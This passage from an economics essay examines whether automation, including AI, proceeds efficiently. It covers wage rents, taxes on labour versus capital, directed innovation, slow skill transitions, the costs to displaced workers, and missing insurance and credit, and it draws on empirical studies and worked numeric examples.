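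The objection is stronger if people use up resources competing for well-paid jobs, for example by lobbying for licensing rules or staying unemployed until a vacancy appears. Acemoglu and Restrepo rule this out by assuming that workers get high-rent jobs at random. Where such competition is common, removing the rent also saves those resources, so their estimate of the loss is too high.

### Pay cuts that nobody discusses

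The translator could avoid the problem by offering to work for 75. She would earn 15 more than in her next-best job, and the agency would pay 5 less than for the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that rents do not cause excessive automation where workers and employers bargain this efficiently. Many theories of the labour market assume such bargaining, so in them a job ends only when no wage would suit both sides.

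Davis and Krolikowski (2023), in *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin*, tested this assumption by surveying people in Illinois who had begun collecting unemployment benefits in autumn 2018. They asked whether each person would have accepted a pay cut of a given size to stay another 12 months, and whether that cut would have saved the job. The table gives the results for permanent layoffs, from the summary in Microeconomic Insights.

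| Pay cut | Would have accepted it | Would have accepted it and thought it would save the job |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 23% |
| 10% | 52% | 16% |
| 15% | 44% | 18% |
| 20% | 38% | 13% |
| 25% | 32% | 12% |

Fewer than 3% had discussed any cut in pay, benefits or hours with their employer. When asked why not, nearly 40% said they didn't know, 36% thought a cut would not have saved the job, and 16% said it would have hurt morale or driven away the best workers. Among people who had lost union jobs, 45% said their contracts prevented cuts. Very few blamed minimum-wage laws. In the 2023 draft, half of those who would have refused the proposed cut had better options, and 38% found the offer insulting.

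An employer's caution about cutting pay may be sensible, since a cut for one person can upset everyone else. But airline pilots took large, permanent pay cuts after the September 2001 attacks without any lasting, substantial fall in productivity.

The survey is good evidence that pay often fails to adjust when a job is at risk, but weaker evidence about how many jobs a pay cut would save. Only about 9% of the people invited completed the first questionnaire, and the last column of the table relies on workers' guesses about what their employers would have done. Davis and Krolikowski also didn't look separately at jobs lost to machines. A pay cut may help a firm through a bad year, but a translator who accepts 80 to match a machine's cost this year may have to accept 40 next year, and by then she would do better to leave.

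### Taxes on work and taxes on machines

Taxes can distort the choice between people and machines even if nobody earns a rent. Suppose the translator values a day at home at 60 and has no other job to go to. If the tax on wages is 25%, an agency must pay her 80 for her to take home 60. An untaxed machine that costs 70 is cheaper, so the agency uses it and saves 10. The translator is no worse off at home, but the government loses 20 in tax. Society loses 10 overall, because it spends 70 on the machine to free time worth 60.

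The tax does no such harm if she moves to another job with the same tax. If her new employer pays 80, it gets work worth 80, so replacing her in her old job with a machine that costs 70 is efficient. The tax matters because some people who lose their jobs stop working or work less.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that American taxes took 25.5% to 33.5% of labour income. The effective rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. They calculated that the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. In their analysis, labour should bear the lower rate because workers and savers respond to taxes about equally, while rents and other frictions already keep employment too low.

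Adopting those rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.0%. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38% of consumption. The people drawn into work would produce more, but they would give up time they value.

Brookings, which published the paper by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, says the reforms they examined focused on cutting back the rule that lets firms deduct the cost of a machine immediately instead of over its working life. In 2025 Congress did the opposite and made full immediate deduction permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) shows that the change cut the share of the return on a new investment that corporations pay in tax from 10.8% to 3.3% for equipment, and from 20.2% to 1.8% for ready-made software. For research and development, the rate fell from −28.5% to −47.2%, which means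 that an existing subsidy grew. Equipment bought entirely with borrowed money now also has a negative rate, of about −21%.

We can't subtract one set of rates from the other, because they come from different methods and the Congressional Research Service gives no figure for labour. But the tax advantage of machines has clearly grown. Its effect on investment is probably modest. The 2025 changes lowered the cost of using capital by 2.3%, which the Congressional Research Service expects to raise investment by about 1.4%.

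Some critics, such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020), reject the whole argument. Responding to a related MIT report, ITIF disputed the comparison of tax rates and warned that higher taxes on machinery would significantly reduce wage growth. This could happen, because workers with more equipment usually produce more. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish between buying better machines for tasks that are already automated and using machines for new tasks. Buying better machines for automated tasks raises output without displacing anyone, so a general tax on capital is poorly targeted. In some cases they would reduce that tax and discourage additional automation directly.

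### What employers don't know about their workers

Employers may also misjudge the cost of labour because they don't know which tasks their workers mind doing. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, Valenzuela-Stookey (2025) studied a firm with two kinds of task. The firm knows how productive its workers are, but only the workers know how burdensome they find each task. Workers will leave if the firm overloads them.

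A translation agency, for instance, needs people to translate texts and to take calls from clients. Some translators hate the calls, but if the agency excuses everyone who says so, others will pretend to hate them too. It can instead offer a choice between a few calls with a moderate amount of translation and no calls with a lot of translation. The heavier load deters people who don't mind the calls from choosing the second option. The agency therefore uses translation work both to get texts translated and to get people to reveal their preferences.

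If workers have similar preferences, translation's role in sorting staff hardly matters. Automating translation frees people for calls, so calls become cheaper to staff and the value that workers add for the firm falls. If preferences differ widely, automation leaves the agency with less translation to hand out, which makes it harder to sort staff. Calls can then become more expensive to staff, and the value that workers add can rise.

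The dividing line depends on how burdensome each worker finds one task relative to the other. If this ratio is spread evenly among workers and the highest ratio is no more than twice the lowest, the reversal cannot happen.

Private information can push firms towards too much or too little automation, whereas the fixed markups in Acemoglu and Restrepo always push them towards too much. An employer has to grant people favours to get honest answers, which gives it a reason to use machines instead, but automating one task can make the rest of the work harder to organise. This result is far from a prediction about wages, because the basic model keeps pay fixed and has only one employer. A firm that was free to choose how much to automate would also avoid the most extreme cases, in which giving some tasks back to people would get more done at lower cost.

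### Which machines get invented

Wages influence inventors' choices as well as firms'. Suppose an inventor can develop either a machine that does a translator's job at a running cost of 95 a day or a tool that adds 4 a day to the value of a translator's work. Agencies that pay their translators 100 a day would pay up to 5 a day for the machine and up to 4 for the tool, so the inventor develops the machine. If the translator's next-best job is worth 60 a day, the machine leaves society 35 a day worse off, while the tool would have left it 4 a day better off. Agencies have no reason to pay the inventor for keeping the translator's work valuable.

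Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation of this kind "so-so", meaning that the machine is just good enough to replace people but saves very little. Self-checkout tills are a common example, since they don't make cashiers more productive and shoppers do some of the work. The Tax Foundation objects that this description leaves out what cashiers produce after they leave the tills. The objection is correct if they quickly find work worth as much as their old wage, in which case so-so automation brings a small gain. It is wasteful only when the wage overstates what the workers could produce elsewhere, but then the waste is large compared with the saving. A machine that costs 99 saves the agency only 1, but the translator loses 40, the same amount as with a machine that costs 30.

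The historical estimates suggest that other kinds of invention have raised productivity more than automation has. American productivity rose by about 30% between 1980 and 2016, and automation contributed at most 1.3 percentage points of this in Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimates. They credit the rest to other technologies, including those that created new tasks for people, gave them better tools or improved machines already in use. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that when research on automation replaces research that would help workers, a government has reason to redirect research, even if taxes on labour and capital are already at their best levels.

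Korinek and Stiglitz make a broader case for steering innovation, one that doesn't depend on rents. If a government could compensate losers at no cost, it should favour the inventions with the largest total gain. Since compensation is costly and often doesn't happen, it may be worth accepting a smaller total gain in return for inventions that raise demand for low-paid workers. Korinek and Stiglitz would favour technologies that work alongside labour, and would consider the incomes of the workers affected and how much labour goes into the goods in question. Steering is more useful where the safety net is weaker. But if machines eventually make most labour nearly worthless, they argue, propping up demand for it would achieve little and redistributing income would work better.

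The practical objection is that officials may not know which technologies to favour. To judge the translation machine, they would need to know its full cost and what the translator could produce elsewhere, and Hayek thought no planner could collect such scattered knowledge. Blocking the machine saves society 20 a day when the machine costs 80, but loses society 30 a day once that cost falls to 30, and a ban could easily still be in place by then. AI is especially hard to classify in advance, because a translation agency can use the same language model to replace a translator or to help her check her work. Firms would also have a strong incentive to describe their products as helpful to workers.

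Taxing labour and machines more evenly would require officials to know much less, since they would not have to choose between inventions. But it would leave rents in place, so firms would still have an incentive to automate the best-paid work first.

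## How fast workers, skills and capital can follow prices

Workers and capital take time to respond to a price, even one that correctly measures what labour costs society. If a machine cuts the price of a day's translation from 100 to 30, the first welfare theorem describes the outcome only after the translators have settled into other jobs and the agencies have given up the offices they no longer need. The price can fall overnight, but learning a new profession takes years and an office building lasts for decades. People therefore have to choose what to learn and build without knowing the future prices that will determine whether it pays off.

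### Markets for things that do not exist yet

Arrow and Debreu dealt with time by treating the same thing at two dates as two different goods. In their model, buyers and sellers agree today on the price of an hour of nursing in 2035. They set a separate price for each contingency, for example one if machines can work night shifts by then and another if they can't. If markets were complete in this sense, a student could look up what nurses and engineers will earn and sell her future work before enrolling to train for it. Employers would buy in the same market, so the number of people in training would match the number of jobs.

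Hardly any markets let workers sell their labour in advance, as farmers can sell wheat before the harvest. One reason is that American courts won't force a person to do work she has promised to do. An employer who bought an engineer's time in advance at a wage of 120 would probably lose her if the market wage rose to 150. Another is that many of the firms that will hire engineers in 2035 don't exist yet. People also can't list every event they might want a contract to cover. In 2015, few would have thought of a contract that paid out if language models learned to write software. Some arrangements partly replace these markets. For example, an army may pay for a medical degree in return for several years of service.

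Sufficiently accurate forecasts can replace many of the missing markets. In 1972 the economist Roy Radner described an equilibrium in which markets open one after another and everyone correctly foresees what prices would be after each possible event. Students lack this foresight, and the figure they can find most easily is what graduates earn now.

### Too many engineers, then too few

Suppose 50,000 engineers graduate each year and start on $100,000. A new technology then raises the demand for engineers. If *Q* is the number of graduates in thousands and *W* the starting salary in thousands of dollars:

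- employers pay *W* = 180 − *Q*
- four years later, *Q* = 50 + ½(*W* − 100), because the course takes four years and students choose it by today's salary

At a salary of $120,000, 60,000 students would choose engineering and employers would hire all of them. But the market doesn't go there directly.

| Years after the change | Graduates each year | Starting salary | Students entering each year |
|---|---|---|---|
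| 0–3 | 50,000 | $130,000 | 65,000 |
| 4–7 | 65,000 | $115,000 | 57,500 |
| 8–11 | 57,500 | $122,500 | 61,250 |
| 12–15 | 61,250 | $118,750 | 59,375 |

Economists call this a cobweb, after the pattern it makes on a diagram of supply and demand. Each swing here is half as large as the one before. If students responded more than twice as strongly to salaries, the swings would grow.

The high salary in the first four years isn't a sign of waste, because nobody can train an engineer faster. Waste begins in year 4, when each class has 5,000 too many engineers. The last of them gave up another career worth $130,000 a year for work worth $115,000. The average loss among the 5,000 is half that difference, or $7,500, so each such class wastes $37.5 million in its first year at work.

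A market for future engineers would prevent this. If employers offered a salary of $130,000 today for engineers in year 4, 65,000 students would accept but employers would want only 50,000. The salary would have to fall to $120,000, where both numbers are 60,000. A good forecast would work equally well. A student who realises that everyone else has seen the same high salary will expect a lower one by the time she graduates.

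In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), Richard Freeman found evidence that high starting salaries drew more American students into engineering, and that the large classes that graduated about four years later pushed starting salaries down again. These swings don't prove that students are naive, because students who look ahead also respond to current salaries, since high pay often lasts for a while. Ryoo and Rosen concluded in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004) that students do use some forward-looking information. If demand is hard to predict, some classes will be too large even when everyone forecasts as well as possible.

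### Why computers changed jobs more slowly than factories did

Some transitions would be slow even with perfect forecasts. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared two US technological transitions, one that followed manufacturing innovations such as electricity and the assembly line after 1900, and one that followed information and communication technology after 1980. For each period, they used census data on men aged 16 to 64 to measure how employment changed in the occupations most exposed to the new technology. They did the same for pay after 1980, but used historical statistics on manufacturing wages for the earlier period because the census didn't record income before 1940.

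Employment in manufacturing occupations grew rapidly between 1900 and 1920, while relative pay in manufacturing hardly changed. After 1980, relative pay in computer-intensive occupations jumped within ten years, but relative employment rose only after 2000. Over 40 years, the shift in employment was about half as large as in the earlier period.

Slow adoption of computers can't explain this by itself, because pay would then have risen slowly too. Employers wanted more people in these occupations, but for two decades few came. Those who eventually came were mostly young. In the computer transition, the employment response was 124% larger among workers under 30 than among older workers, who hardly moved. In the manufacturing transition, it was only 21% larger.

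Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to how specific the new skills were. A farm worker in 1900 could learn factory work fairly easily, but the tasks in computer-intensive occupations were unlike most other work in 1980. The evidence for 1900 is weaker, because it relies on modern descriptions of what each occupation involves. In their model, each generation responds approximately as follows:

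change in relative employment = η × (change in today's relative wage) + ψ × (change in relative pay over a whole career, as foreseen at its start)

The changes are in percent. The first term covers workers of any age who switch occupations, and the second covers beginners who choose what to learn. If η is zero, nobody switches mid-career, and the mix of occupations changes only as new generations replace old ones. With one worker in 36 leaving each year, replacing half the workforce takes about 25 years. An η of zero fits the computer transition well. A very large η, with everything else unchanged, fits the manufacturing transition.

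In the computer version, people already working in 1980 could expect to miss half of the adjustment. Raising η from 0 to 3 would cut the welfare loss from slow adjustment by a third. That loss is measured against a faster transition that the workers' skills did not allow. Everyone in the basic model foresees wages correctly and affects others only through prices, so the delay, like the four-year wait for engineers, lowers welfare without being inefficient. In one extension, young people learn a skill more easily when many others already have it. Early learners then help later ones and receive nothing for it, so too few people learn the skill early.

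*Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity across Generations*, an earlier version of the research, warns that extrapolating from the early years of such a transition gives too pessimistic a view, because young people keep moving into the better-paid work and the pay gap narrows. This does little to help someone who was 50 when the transition began.

### What a lost job costs

The best-known evidence on workers who have to start again comes from Pennsylvania. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) compared 9,568 people who left their employer between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. All had worked for their employer since at least 1974. In the long term, those who left struggling firms earned on average 25% less a year than they would have otherwise. Their pay began to fall before they left, and even those who found jobs in similar firms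 lost a lot. In the published version, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) also found that the losses varied only slightly with age and sex, and more with workers' local labour markets and former industries.

The figure applies to long-serving workers, many of them in a region with double-digit unemployment. Most studies of this kind also can't separate jobs lost to machines from jobs lost to recession or foreign competition. Jacobson and colleagues left out anyone with no earnings in a calendar year, so their sample excludes people who stopped working altogether.

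A 25% loss of pay does not by itself measure waste. If a translator's pay falls from 100 to 75 and her new pay matches what she produces, replacing her is wasteful only if the machine costs more than 75.

Technological change can reduce a worker's earnings after a job loss even when it didn't cause the loss. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) estimate that it accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after a job loss. They measured the growth in computer and software requirements in each occupation's job advertisements between 2007 and 2017. In their summary of the research, they report that earnings fell most in the occupations where these requirements had grown fastest, and that this pattern was due to workers who changed occupation. For example, an accountant who loses her job in a recession might find that other firms now want software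 skills she never needed, and take lower-paid work that uses her old skills.

When an occupation shrinks gradually, workers lose much less than they did in Pennsylvania, because many keep their jobs until they retire or choose to leave. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 and found that those in declining occupations earned about 2% to 5% less in total over the period than similar workers. The lowest earners in each occupation lost considerably more.

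Time to adjust helps only workers who can move to other jobs. Ek (2025), in *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, found that generalists tended to leave routine work, and that their wages then grew about as fast as those of similar workers who had started outside it. Specialists mostly stayed, and their wages grew more slowly. Experience can lose value even in an occupation that benefits from new technology. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, found that technologies that make workers more productive raised total employment and pay in the affected occupations, but were associated with losses for older or highly paid workers in those occupations.

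### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. By 1940, mechanical switching served more than half of the country's telephone network. Most smaller cities switched their whole network at once, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) could compare cities before and after the change in *Answering the Call of Automation*.

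The number of young women working as operators fell immediately by 50% to 80%. Ten years later, women who had already been operators were less likely to be working than operators in other cities, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to have a job as earlier entrants had been, but more of them became typists and secretaries or worked in restaurants. Wage data from the period are limited, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages had fallen significantly.

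Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that firms found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Cheaper telephone calls don't explain the new jobs, because mechanical switching raised productivity only a little. In manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand, the loss of operators' jobs outweighed the growth of other work.

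Operators made up about 2% of employment among young women, so their case can't show how a labour market would adjust if many large occupations shrank together. It does show that a local economy can recover even if the people who lost their jobs do not, and that the employment rate ten years later can hide their losses.

### Engels' pause

The longest adjustment in this literature came during Britain's Industrial Revolution. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

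Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. New machines and growing cities raised the demand for capital faster than people could save. Profits therefore took a larger share of income, and capital owners reinvested much of them. Wages rose with productivity once the stock of capital had caught up. The pause lasted longer than most working lives, but slow saving isn't a market failure in itself, since building more looms required people to consume less.

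Other historians dispute the facts. Gregory Clark's figures for wages and prices show real wages rising earlier and faster. Nicholas Crafts argued in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022) that labour's share of income changed little. Wages kept pace with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced, but not against the prices of what they bought. A weaver whose output and pay both rise by 20% in terms of cloth can buy no more bread if bread becomes 20% dearer relative to cloth. On this view, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Britain's experience is therefore doubtful evidence that markets take two generations to pass on the gains from machines to workers.

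### Young workers and AI

For AI, the most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms and found no widespread loss of jobs. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

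Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, this gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among older workers. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with tasks.

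Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and comparing occupations with similar levels of education reduces the estimated gap from 18 percentage points to 9. That comparison may understate AI's effect, since AI may be particularly good at what people learn in college. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, but they had returned to their earlier relative position by late 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points below it.

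The firms in the ADP data may not be typical either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in the government's large American Community Survey. The 2-point gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points.

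Other studies have found smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. By 2024, AI chatbots had made no detectable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out effects of more than a percent or two. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), which used online professional profiles and job postings, found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker after accounting for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment in the ADP data, most of the gap remained. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other studies that found lower hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain.

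Some of the disagreement comes from study design. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones can reveal harm to a small group, but other differences between the occupations could be the cause. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't, as in the Danish study, comes closer to measuring the effect of the technology. But it detects jobs that firms never filled poorly, and it misses effects on both groups, such as a general fall in demand for junior staff. National totals can rule out mass displacement, but a 19% gap among workers aged 22 to 25 barely changes them, because that age group makes up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

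Base pay has hardly diverged between jobs more and less exposed to AI, so any adjustment has come through hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that wages may be slow to change, or that AI may have opposite effects on pay that cancel out. Shrinking an occupation by hiring fewer beginners usually costs less than dismissing experienced people, because beginners have less to unlearn. Whether it wastes anything depends on what the young people do instead, and payroll records don't show this for people whom no firm in the sample ever hired.

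### Chips and data centres

Capital has the same problem as training. Existing equipment can go to the highest bidder today, but new equipment has to suit demand in later years.

Prices have rationed scarce memory chips well, and no official has had to decide who gets them. The chips became scarce as AI companies bought more of them, and *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, describes how their higher prices passed into consumer electronics. People who want a phone or a computer then pay more or put off buying one.

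The buyers who drop out are likely to have little money. This is efficient by the theorem's definition, because the chips go to the highest bidders, but a high bid may reflect wealth as much as need.

Building for future demand is harder. The one-gigawatt data centre mentioned earlier costs $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year to run, so over a five-year life it must earn $8.5 billion a year to break even, before interest. Suppose demand is weaker than expected and the data centre earns only $4 billion a year. The owner keeps it running, because closing it would save only the $0.9 billion annual running cost. After five years, the owner has recovered $15.5 billion of the $38 billion. Users enjoy cheap computing in the meantime, but the chips and labour that went into the data centre might have produced more elsewhere.

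Overbuilding can follow the same pattern as the market for engineers. Ten companies may each see today's high price for computing and build for the same future customers. Forward contracts reduce this risk only partly. AI companies have made hundreds of billions of dollars in forward lease commitments, according to Liberty Street Economics, and an owner who signs such a lease before building knows that the building will have a tenant. But unless the tenant's own customers have promised to buy that far ahead, the tenant is also guessing at future demand, and the lease only shifts the risk from the owner to the tenant.

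Liberty Street Economics also reports that America's largest technology firms spent more on investment in the third quarter of 2025 than they earned from operations, and then raised over $100 billion in new debt. Much of that debt depends on productivity gains that have not yet appeared. Insurers, asset managers and pension funds hold overlapping parts of it, so a change in expectations could hurt many of them at once.

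None of this proves that companies are building too much. In the interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel pointed out that an H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, costs more to rent now than three years ago, even though better chips and far more computing power are now available. Anyone who bought H100s on an optimistic forecast has so far been right. But a high rent, like a high engineering salary, is a current price, and it doesn't establish what the next data centre will earn.

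### Does speed itself do damage?

The speed of automation alone does not determine how well markets handle it, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 10,000 translators compete with the machine from the first example, which costs 30 a day. Society gains 30 a day for each translator who moves to another job and loses 30 a day for each who sits idle. The table gives society's daily gain, in thousands, under three assumptions.

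| Year | Agencies replace 2,000 translators a year, and all find work | Agencies replace everyone at once, and all find work | Agencies replace everyone at once, but only 2,000 find work each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 300 | −180 |
| 2 | 120 | 300 | −60 |
| 3 | 180 | 300 | 60 |
| 4 | 240 | 300 | 180 |
| 5 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Average | 180 | 300 | 60 |

If new jobs are available immediately, sudden replacement is the best of the three speeds, and spreading it over five years loses 40% of the gain. If the rest of the economy can absorb only 2,000 people a year, sudden replacement is the worst.

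Even then, the loss in the last column comes from rapid automation combined with pay that doesn't adjust, not from the queue for jobs alone. If translators with nowhere to go offered to keep working for 30 a day, agencies would have no reason to replace them yet. Each year 2,000 would leave for better jobs and machines would take over their work, so the economy would follow the first column without anyone planning it. Rapid automation can also do harm through other frictions, such as workers being unable to borrow while they retrain. The translators' income would still fall sharply on the efficient path.

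Whether a slow transition is efficient depends on what slows it, and the length of the delay alone doesn't reveal the cause. Inventors had developed mechanical call switching by the 1880s, but Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that the telephone company AT&T began automating only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Waiting may be the right choice if reorganising is expensive, but if a firm waits because it has no competitors, or because its managers don't want the trouble, the delay harms other people.

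Workers may also get less help when change is slow. Imas told Patel that a "drip" of displacement could be among the worst outcomes politically, because a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points becomes a national emergency, while a gradual move into worse-paid work does not. He gave the example of the telephone operators, who he said found new work at lower pay. That is more accurate for the women who lost their jobs than for the generation after them.

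## Missing insurance and credit for displaced workers

A translator who loses her job to a machine may earn little while she retrains and then recover much of her old pay. She could keep her spending steady by insuring herself before the machine arrived or by borrowing against her later pay, but in practice she can do very little of either. These limits affect efficiency as well as her comfort, because the first welfare theorem assumes that people can insure against every risk and move income freely between years.

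### Why nobody sells insurance against obsolescence

Private insurers in the United States don't offer general cover against losing a job. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, attributes this to workers knowing more than insurers about their own risk of job loss. In the surveys Hendren used, people's estimates of how likely they were to lose their jobs revealed so much private knowledge that no insurer could make a profit at any price.

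Suppose five translators have chances of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of losing their jobs next year. A policy pays 100 to anyone who does, and each translator would pay up to 10% more than her expected payout. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge at least 30, the average expected payout. The two safest translators would pay only 11 and 22, so they don't buy. The average for the other three is 40, but the safest of them would pay only 33, so she drops out too. The average then rises to 45, and the next translator would pay only 44, which leaves only the translator most likely to lose her job.

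In a 2015 draft, Hendren estimated that a private market for unemployment insurance could exist only if people would pay at least 75% more than their expected payout, and they seem willing to pay far less. People also cut their spending as soon as they learn that they may lose their job, and their spouses become more likely to look for work.

Insurance can also change behaviour, since a well-insured translator has less reason to keep her job or find another. Partly for this reason, public unemployment insurance covers only people whose employers have laid them off, according to Equitable Growth, an American research organisation. A government can stop low-risk workers from dropping out by making everyone contribute. But unemployment insurance typically covers months without work, not years of lower pay in a new occupation.

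A policy that covered a whole occupation would avoid some of these problems. In *The New Financial Order* (2003), the economist Robert Shiller proposed "livelihood insurance" that would pay out when average income in an occupation fell. A single translator, for example, can't change her occupation's average, and she probably knows little more about it than the insurer does. However, all translators would claim at once, perhaps for decades, so the insurer would need investments that do well when translators do badly, such as shares in the companies that make the machines. Translators could buy such shares themselves, but only if they had enough savings.

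Credit for retraining has a similar problem. A bank can repossess a house if the borrower stops paying, but it can't repossess a nursing qualification, and no court will make the borrower work as a nurse. A displaced worker who borrows to train as a nurse may drop out of the course, choose an easier job or go bankrupt, and she knows more about these risks than the bank does. She also applies for the loan when she has no payslip to show.

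### When price changes stop cancelling out

Economists judge markets with missing insurance by a weaker standard called constrained efficiency, because it would be unfair to call a market wasteful for lacking insurance that nobody could supply. This standard compares the market outcome with what a planner could achieve while facing the same missing markets. Market outcomes are usually inefficient even by this standard.

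A fall in translators' pay normally just moves income from them to buyers. People also change what they do in response, but Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, explain that a small adjustment leaves them almost no better or worse off, because they had already made their best choices at the old prices. This reasoning fails when markets are missing or people lack information. Greenwald and Stiglitz concluded that some tax or subsidy could then almost always make everyone better off, though they set aside whether a real government would choose the right one.

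Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, in *Existence, Regularity, and Constrained Suboptimality of Competitive Allocations When the Asset Market Is Incomplete*, reached a similar result for economies with several goods and too few financial assets to cover every risk. Their planner can't create new kinds of insurance, only change how much of each existing asset people hold. These changes affect later prices, and in almost every such economy the planner can use this to make everyone better off. The theorem establishes that an improvement exists, but not that it is large or easy to find.

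### One worker who can borrow and one who cannot

Suppose machines take over translation, and a translator earns 20 in the first year, while she retrains, and 100 in the second. At a zero interest rate, she would borrow 40 and spend 60 each year, but if she can't borrow, she spends 20 and then 100.

Suppose a small tax delays some of the machines, which raises translators' pay by 10 in the first year. To compensate everyone else, the government limits entry to the translators' new occupation, which lowers their pay by 11 in the second year. Everyone else loses 10 in the first year and gains 11 in the second. The delayed machines were barely worth installing, so we can ignore the effect on total output.

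| | Pay in year 1 | Pay in year 2 | Spending if she can borrow | Spending if she cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 20 | 100 | 60 and 60 | 20 and 100 |
| Slower automation | 30 | 89 | 59.50 and 59.50 | 30 and 89 |

The policy transfers 1 from the translator who can borrow to everyone else over the two years, with no net gain. The translator who can't borrow is better off, because 10 is worth much more to her now, when she is living on 20, than next year, when she will be living on 100. If an extra unit of spending is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, as economists often assume, she would give up as much as 33 next year for 10 now. She gives up only 11, so she and everyone else both gain.

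The wage change works like a loan to the translator that no bank would make. Everyone else lends her 10 now by paying more for translation and gets back 11 later. No single firm would arrange this, because its own machines hardly affect what translators earn. An ordinary loan of 40 would help her more, but the test of constrained efficiency rules that loan out.

### Which price changes matter

Even when markets are missing, only some falls in wages or prices are inefficient. Dávila and Korinek (2016), in *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, distinguish two kinds of price effect that can cause inefficiency. They had financial crises in mind, but the same reasoning applies to wages.

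They call one kind a distributive externality. It arises when a price change moves income between people who value it differently at that moment. Its size is the product of three quantities:

- the difference in how much the two sides value income at that time, compared with income at other times
- the amount that each side buys or sells
- the change in the price

A translator who can't borrow suffers from such an externality because she has to sell her labour at a low wage when she most needs money. If she could insure and borrow freely, the first quantity would be zero, and even a collapse in her wage would not cause inefficiency.

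The other kind, a collateral externality, works through how much people can borrow. Suppose a town's main employer automates and the price of a typical house falls from 200 to 150. Banks lend up to 80% of a house's value. A worker with a mortgage of 110 could have borrowed another 50 while she retrained, but now she can borrow only 10. She is worse off even if she never meant to sell the house.

Dávila and Korinek show that collateral externalities generally lead people to borrow too much beforehand, but that distributive externalities can make borrowing and investment either too high or too low. By the same logic, if the people who are short of money mostly buy what machines make, automation helps them when they need it most, and firms may automate too little.

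An earlier example in Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, also shows that producers can take either too little or too much risk. Two groups produce different goods, and neither can insure. In one version, each group's good year is the other's bad year. If everyone concentrated more of their production in their own good year, each group's product would be cheap when the other group was poor, and both would gain. But no single producer can move the price, so they all take too little risk. With different numbers, they take too much. The possible gain in the first version is tiny, about a tenth of a percent of expected utility.

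### Why firms may automate too fast

The general theorems therefore don't settle whether automation is too fast or too slow. Beraja and Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, give conditions under which it is too fast. In their model, half the workers start in an occupation that machines can take over, and the other half start in one they can't. Automation lowers pay in the first occupation and raises it in the second, because the two kinds of work complement each other.

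Displaced workers want to move to the second occupation, but they only occasionally get the chance. They may spend time unemployed or retraining, and they lose some productivity when they move. Their income therefore drops and later partly recovers, so they would like to borrow in the meantime. Beraja and Zorzi cite studies which found that people who lose their jobs try to borrow but often can't keep up their spending, and that borrowing limits affect whether unemployed people retrain.

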